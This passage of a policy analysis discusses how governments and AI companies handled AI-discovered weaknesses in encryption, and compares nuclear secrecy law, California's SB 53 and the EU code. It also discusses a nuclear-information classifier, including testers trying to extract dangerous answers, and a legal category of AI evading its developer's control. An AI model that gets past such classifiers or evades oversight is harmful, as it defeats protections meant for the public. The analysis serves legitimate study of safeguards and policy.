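Saying so little also encouraged guessing. Within two days, several well-known security specialists had published opinions about which systems were affected. Some had been briefed, and others were guessing from the NSA's guidance, which told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods. The guidance was weak evidence of which systems were affected, because none of those methods was approved for such networks and the agency did not say that anyone had broken them. A respected expert's guess saves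 attackers some work if it is right and sends defenders to the wrong system if it is wrong. The government could have foreseen the guessing, so it counts as a drawback of issuing a partial warning.

### What defenders got in return

Unlike most warnings about a flaw, this one came when the replacement standards had already existed for more than two years. The advice is to adopt them whichever of the older systems is affected, so officials could give the public most of what it needed without revealing the weakness.

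The warning has already changed some plans. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call the day it was made. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, according to Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

Government deadlines are much later. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives agencies until 2030 to replace the way their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to replace digital signatures on those systems, and until 2035 to finish everything else. In October NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which sets out its approach to the change. Six weeks later NIST promised a more aggressive timetable. The two companies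 that know most about the weaknesses intend to finish at least three years before the order's first deadline. That may reflect how serious they think the problem is, but AI companies are also unusually attractive targets and have more engineers to spare than a typical government agency.

Defenders have no basis for setting priorities. A large bank may use cryptography in thousands of places and cannot change them all at once. If it knew which systems were weakest, it could start there. NIST's suggestion to begin with high-risk and critical systems is sensible, but a bank could have worked that out without the advice. Soghoian fears an upgrade as big as the one for the year 2000 computer problem, without the years of planning and testing that preceded it. Rushed changes can take important services offline and introduce ordinary software flaws that are easier to exploit than the mathematical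 weakness.

The official messages were also hard to reconcile. The joint announcement by the US agencies played down any immediate danger. On the same day, the NSA's release, reproduced in Tsai's (2026) *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat" and told operators to accelerate "immediately". Both messages can be true when a repair takes years and enemies are already storing traffic, but the agencies did little to explain this. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Other specialists urged calm the next day. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly, according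 to Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

NIST writes the civilian standards, so it could have helped. Soghoian complains that NIST's statement named no algorithms and seemed to express confidence only about the lattice results Anthropic had published. People who wanted technical guidance had to rely on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

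Investors also reacted to the uncertainty, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to prove ownership, fell sharply after the announcement. Traders had no more information than anyone else, so the fall is not evidence that bitcoin is affected. Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, considers the scare overblown. The news site that ran the column had reported a few days earlier that "quantum-safe" tokens surged as bitcoin sank. A vague warning can cost people money even if what they own is sound, and it rewards anyone who sells an alternative, whether or not it is any good.

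### Proving a secret claim

For now the public has to take the findings on trust. A hash like those Anthropic publishes for software flaws could later prove what the companies knew and when, but it would not show today that the findings are correct.

A stronger tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser helped introduce in the 1980s. It can convince a reader that somebody has a solution without revealing it. In principle, the companies could prove that they have an attack that takes a given amount of computation. But they would have to state which system the attack works on, which is the detail they most want to withhold. So a zero-knowledge proof is most useful once the target is public and only the method remains secret.

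A simpler option is to brief more independent experts and let them give their opinions publicly, as CIRG did for the lattice papers. Soghoian understands that the people who know have promised secrecy and risk losing their access to information if they speak. Experts are less reassuring if they can say only what the government approves.

### Stopping the research to stop theft

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The fear is reasonable, and more so for a mathematical method than for a model. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, but that would hardly slow the theft of an algorithm, which may fit in a few pages or in one employee's memory. The companies have therefore tightened security and restricted who can see the findings.

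It is less clear that a pause is the right response to theft. Pausing prevents new secrets from accumulating but doesn't protect those already written down, and a thief who stole the model could repeat the search. A pause on all AI cryptography research would also stop the companies from testing the post-quantum standards that organizations are hurrying to adopt. If those standards have a serious weakness, it would be much easier to deal with in 2027 than after the world has finished installing them. A narrower pause, limited to attacks on the cryptography now in use, would still allow most of this testing. None of the reports makes clear how broad the pauses were.

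### Letting the government decide

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 6 December that research into code-breaking is a "huge national security issue" and that the government is right to decide how it happens and who sees the results. There is a good case for this, because a company cannot judge how a disclosure would affect intelligence operations it knows nothing about, and nobody elected it to decide when millions of other organisations learn that their systems are weak. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with enough skilled people to handle an encryption crisis.

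The weakness in the argument is that the government has conflicting interests. The NSA protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, and an unrepaired flaw in widely used encryption helps it do the latter. A first look would let the agency use each new finding before anyone else heard of it. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it knows about, but Soghoian argues that the process does not give equal weight to secrecy and safety.

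In this case the agency did warn people, which is some evidence that it put defence first. But Soghoian also says the NSA may have already known about the weaknesses, and that only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. If its mathematicians had found them without AI, another country's might have too, and the weaknesses would be harder to keep secret than the number of AI companies suggests.

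Altman's argument supports giving the decision to a public authority, but not necessarily to an intelligence agency or to one that works in secret. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after the NSA examined them. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's handling of encryption. Outsiders can't tell whether such secret decisions are good. The Commerce Department, which has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography, or NIST would have less of a conflict of interest than the NSA, though either would probably still need the NSA's expertise.

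### Slowing disclosure or slowing discovery

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, since people need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research. The NSA's proposals do not separate these two questions. She argues that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries can make them whether or not American companies do. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in demand for cryptography, though her interest in this question is less obvious.

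Her distinction is useful because the two policies have different drawbacks. Withholding a method for a year inconveniences other researchers and makes the public rely on trust, while not looking for the method leaves defenders unaware that they need one of the remedies. If Anthropic and OpenAI had never tested their models for this skill, the weaknesses would still exist, but nobody would have issued the December warning.

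Her claim about adversaries is less decisive than it sounds, because a pause might delay those who depend on stealing American work or copying published ideas, even though it cannot prevent them from making the discovery. Delay is valuable when people use the time to replace their systems. Whether the pause delays anyone depends on how good the other laboratories are, and the companies noted that American labs are not the only ones. It would not slow a laboratory that was already working on the problem independently.

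Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes the broader case for openness in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026). He argues that restricting the people who look for weaknesses would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Industry leaders and independent experts made similar objections in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

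Castro pairs open research with responsible disclosure, so he is not asking for every attack to be published immediately. His argument is strongest against the proposed limits on commercial users. The cryptographers best placed to test a new system often work at universities, and under those limits they would have to test it without the strongest tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said they are increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Like the biology filters on Fable 5, those safeguards may obstruct legitimate research.

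Vetted access would reduce the problem, but security clearances, a strict form of it, suit this field badly. The US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, and many leading cryptographers are from other countries. People with clearances also accept limits on what they may publish.

Open research is a better guide to disclosing flaws in software, which can be repaired quickly, than flaws in mathematics that is already in use. Replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years, so full publication in December would have shown attackers how to break the encryption long before most defenders could finish replacing it.

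### How long the secret might last

Two companies separately made discoveries in what they called "recent months". There was already a public example of such overlap. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had defeated test versions of a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. A second team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme by a different mathematical route, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). No system in use was affected. The episode suggests that once models reach a certain level of capability, several groups can succeed against the same target at about the same time.

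A withheld method is less likely to stay secret when more groups could find it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one other laboratory has a 5% chance each month of finding the method. The secret then has a 54% chance of lasting a year. With three such laboratories the chance is 0.95 to the power of 36, or about 16%, and with five it is about 5%. The real monthly chance of discovery is unknown. It probably rose on 2 December, because more people now have a reason to look, and it will rise again as models improve.

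Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, those weaknesses are fairly easy for a model of that strength to find, and other groups will probably find them too. If they found different ones, there are probably more that neither has found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. If each company had found four weaknesses, all the same, the estimate would be 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or four in total. If they had only one in common, the estimate would be 16, including nine that neither company had found. The method assumes that the two searches were independent. Models trained on much the same mathematics may favour the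 same targets, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

Only an organisation that has seen both companies' reports, such as the NSA, can make that estimate. If both companies found the same weaknesses, there would be more reason to replace the affected systems quickly and less reason to worry about further research. If they found mostly different ones, the case for continuing to search would be stronger, because nobody is preparing for the weaknesses that haven't been reported.

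Neither case supports relying on secrecy until 2035. Open-weight models trail the best released models by a few months. The models that made these discoveries were ahead of anything released, so the public could wait somewhat longer for an equivalent, with a year or two a plausible guess. That would last until the companies' own planned switch by mid-2027, but not until the first federal deadline in 2030. Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, which will become readable once a practical attack exists.

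### The controls that failed in the 1990s

Reuters describes the NSA's ideas as potentially the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs. Castro recounts the best-known episode, in which the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip in 1993. The device would encrypt communications, while government agencies held spare keys they could use when authorised. Technology companies and security researchers opposed it. The computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a serious vulnerability in the design, and the administration later dropped the plan.

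The episode is a good argument for letting outsiders examine cryptography, because a researcher outside the government found a flaw in a system that government experts had designed. If a rule gave the NSA the first look at significant findings, a researcher like Blaze who used AI to find such a flaw today might have to submit it to the agency it would embarrass.

The failure of encryption controls in the 1990s is less persuasive as evidence that controls cannot work now. Anyone with a computer could copy an encryption program, and foreign programmers could write their own. Today the strongest models belong to a few companies that need enormous data centres, so a government can reach most of the relevant researchers by contacting those companies, at least until other countries' models or open-weight ones catch up. The new proposals are also meant to stop attacks from spreading, so users could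 be worse off if the controls failed suddenly, whereas the earlier controls restricted strong protection and ordinary users were safer when they failed.

The government's later record also affects how people receive its advice. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys. NIST withdrew the method, and the affair damaged confidence in both agencies. In 2026, both were telling the world to adopt new standards quickly, and one of them would not explain why. CIRG's public support for the switch helps because its members could base it on papers that anyone can read.

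The proposed clearances would be a large step, even with few companies to supervise, because the US government has rarely required clearances for theoretical work outside fields such as nuclear weapons design.

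## Laws that define dangerous information: nuclear secrecy and California's AI act

Nuclear weapons design is unusual because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, puts the whole subject under government control, including for people who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, takes nearly the opposite approach by excluding risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere.

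### Secret from the moment it exists

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, makes some information secret without the usual decision by an official to classify it. The Act calls this information Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category includes "all data concerning design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". It also includes data on producing "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using it to generate energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it. The US Code, as published by govinfo, requires officials to keep reviewing what they can release without undue risk.

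According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor are the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Presidential orders protect most other government secrets.

The definition does not mention who produced the data or how, so a physicist who works out a weapon design alone at home has created Restricted Data. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976, using only public information, to show that plutonium needed better protection. They report that the government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute.

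These provisions penalize people who communicate or receive Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Working out a design is not in itself a crime under them. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government used that last power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government accepted that much of the science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it presented "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

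Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. Such a country would be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not yet to discover it. He also weighed the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it. This comparison is flawed because it favours the government whenever the imagined harm is terrible enough, however unlikely it is.

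The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed similar information in a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution lets the government restrict what a private person works out from public sources. A trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts, so the question is still open.

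The lawsuit also created an attention hazard. By suing, the government confirmed that Morland had got something important right, and the publicity encouraged other people to look for the same answer. A court order against one magazine could not stop them from researching it in a library.

### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

The definition doesn't require a human author. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be Restricted Data, even if the model only combined public sources, as Morland did. They think courts would probably find someone liable, and note that federal officials could use a subpoena to examine a suspect model's output.

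The easiest case is a user who extracts a design in order to attack the United States, because the Act covers receiving Restricted Data as well as communicating it. The developer's liability would depend on what it had reason to believe. Once Judge Warren had decided that the article was dangerous, he took it almost for granted that the publisher met this standard. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court might treat developers the same way, especially those that have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models, as Anthropic did in 2024. That would be bad because it would punish companies for publishing honest safety reports.

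But the comparison with *The Progressive* is weaker than they suggest. Officials had read Morland's article and told the magazine what worried them before Judge Warren ruled, while a developer usually learns that its model has given a dangerous answer only afterwards, if at all. Warren was deciding whether to delay an article, whereas a criminal conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt of the developer's state of mind. A developer would be at much greater legal risk if it ignored an official warning about a specific weakness in its model.

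Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be born secret if anyone who downloads them can retrieve nuclear secrets. With a closed model, filters can keep the secrets from the public, so perhaps only the model's answers would count as born secret. If weights can be born secret, a developer could create Restricted Data during training without knowing it, and then communicate it to the whole world by releasing the weights.

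Developers would also struggle to obey such a rule. A company without security clearances cannot compare its model's answers with the real secrets, and a government expert who recognises a correct answer may not be allowed to say so. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and give small developers a way to get their models tested, since only large companies have informal contacts with officials.

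### A filter built from secret knowledge

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, found a partial solution. In April 2024 the NNSA began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

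After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the agency share it. The company therefore learned what to look for without receiving the secrets behind the list. It used the list to build a classifier, the kind of filter it also uses for biology.

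Anthropic, in turn, could not give its users' conversations to a national security agency, so it tested the filter on artificial ones. It wrote more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. In results published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and missed the other 5.2%, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out. It raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

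Those figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, since missing 5.2% of them gives the overall error rate of 3.8%. If there were about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, so the test could not rule out a 1% rate.

A 1% false-positive rate would matter a great deal in real use. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

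The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations.

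The method works only where a government already has the secret knowledge and can safely describe its outline. No agency controls virology in the same way, and much of what a biological attacker might want is in scientific journals. Two members of Congress, Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, have proposed making such tests routine for nuclear risks. Their ATOMIC Act would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test AI systems before public release, according to Deseret News (2026).

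### California's exception for public information

California's SB 53 applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a model. The law does not ban any particular answer from a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

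The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release, will materially contribute to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing one of these things:

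- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law then excludes risks from information that the public can already find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Foundation models, meaning general-purpose AI models, do not count as public sources. Lawmakers added this exception by amendment and also dropped a planned requirement for independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. Because SB 53 is about planning and reporting, the exception determines which dangers a company must assess, and a company that reads it too broadly will leave required risks out of its safety report.

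The exception is a simplified form of marginal risk. It depends on whether similar information is available, not on how long somebody would need to find it or whether they would recognise its importance, so it ignores the attention hazard. It improves on the usual comparison in one respect, because a company cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. That prevents some of the gradual accumulation of risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about. But a forum post appears to count as a public source even if its author copied the text from a chatbot, so AI output can still become part of the baseline.

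### Assembled facts and new findings

Suppose a model combines facts from forty public papers into a plan for a biological attack and explains the plan to a beginner. The company might argue that every fact was public. The attorney general could reply that no public source presents the facts in that form.

The attorney general has the better argument. The exception requires the public information to be in a similar form, and much of "expert-level assistance" consists of choosing the right facts and explaining them. If it were enough for the separate facts to be public, the exception would cover most of what a model can learn from public text and leave little of the weapons clause. No court appears to have ruled on the point, but Judge Warren accepted much the same argument from the government about Morland's article.

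The two laws differ more clearly over a dangerous plan that someone has already published in full. California's exception covers a model that repeats the plan, but a plan for a nuclear weapon remains Restricted Data until the government declassifies it. Because the Atomic Energy Act can cover information that anyone can find, it is a poor guide to how much harm an answer adds.

If a model designs an unknown toxin that could kill thousands of people, the developer cannot use the exception for public information to leave the risk out of its assessment, because no public source describes the toxin. But a new finding still has to fit the rest of the definition, and the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found probably do not. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a spy who used one of these weaknesses would be directing the attack.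 The law was written mainly for weapons and for AI systems acting alone, so it can fail to cover a discovery that is dangerous when people use it.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the state learns about unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but they have no duty to include discoveries that fall outside the definition.

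SB 53 improves the rules on redaction. Companies may remove material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Under that rule, a note that an appendix is redacted, like the unexplained one in Anthropic's February risk report, should come with a reason. Companies must also keep the full version for five years, but the law does not automatically give anyone else access to it, so outsiders would still have to trust the stated reason.

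### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter lists four risks that signatories must always consider, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. It focuses on whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the damage they could do. It has no general exception for public information. Public availability still counts as evidence, since a model that repeats a textbook lowers the barriers very little, but it doesn't settle the assessment on its own.

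This suits the forty papers better than California's exception does, because the assessment can account for how much the explanation helps a beginner. But somebody has to measure that help. Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year to prepare and run, and could not distinguish a doubling of success from no effect. Checking for a similar public source is much easier, even if it is a less useful test.

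### The rules in December 2026

All three sets of rules are in force, although the European code binds only through the AI Act behind it.

| Rule | Does public availability matter? | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | No, unless the government has declassified the information | Do not communicate Restricted Data with harmful intent or reason to expect harm | In force, with the born-secret reading unsettled |
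| California's SB 53 | Yes, similar public information is exempt | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | As evidence of how much a model adds | Assess and reduce the risk, and report to the EU's AI Office | AI Act duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |

Federal law can override SB 53, and officials in Washington have tried to make that happen. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In June 2026 two House members released a draft bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.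 The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as setting uniform national standards on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports.

A Senate draft would go further by overriding state laws and letting the federal government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December, so SB 53 remains unchanged.

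The Atomic Energy Act might override the nuclear part of SB 53. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may give the federal government exclusive authority over nuclear information, but they were discussing SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 53 conflicts less with the federal scheme because it asks companies how they manage the risk and does not control nuclear data directly. In 1984, the Supreme Court also allowed state-law damages against the operator of a plutonium plant, although the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety. Even if a court ruled that federal law overrides the nuclear part of SB 53, the rest would probably survive, because its provisions are separable.

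### The free-speech objection

The US First Amendment protects much dangerous speech, and courts are most suspicious of orders that stop a publication in advance, known as prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and that restricting the release of open models or access to closed ones would be an administrative one. The same objection would apply to the NSA's proposed limits on code-breaking research.

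Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also expect it to protect text from language models, because people use the models as tools. On this view, a ban on certain answers would restrict the user, though the model would not necessarily have rights of its own.

The objection has a political side too. Citizens cannot judge a weapons policy if the government decides what they may know about the weapons, which was Morland's reason for writing. They also cannot tell whether officials are hiding a danger or a mistake.

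The usual reply is that some true information is more a tool for crime than a contribution to debate. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, because the murderer had followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. Similarly, a 1999 federal law punishes people who teach others to make weapons of mass destruction if they intend the lesson to lead to violence or know that the learner intends to use it for violence.

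These rules depend on intent, so they don't restrict textbooks and journals. But this also makes them hard to apply to AI developers, who offer the same model to hundreds of millions of people and seldom intend any particular answer. A rule based on what the developer knew and ignored would fit better, and would interfere less with research than declaring a whole subject secret.

SB 53 mostly avoids the objection because it restricts no information. But it compels companies to speak, which can also violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. Test results and safety procedures are more factual and less politically contested, so SB 53 should be easier to defend.

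The First Amendment limits only the government, so a company that filters its own model does not violate it. That changes if officials order or pressure the company to filter. Anthropic's voluntary nuclear classifier is therefore less open to a First Amendment challenge than a law requiring the same filter, although a user who is refused may see no difference.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool, given how far Morland and Phillips got with public sources. They suggest putting more effort into controls at later stages. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard. In biology, screening DNA orders offers similar but weaker protection. Somebody exploiting a weakness in encryption needs only the method and enough computing power, so governments have much less to control once the method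 is out.
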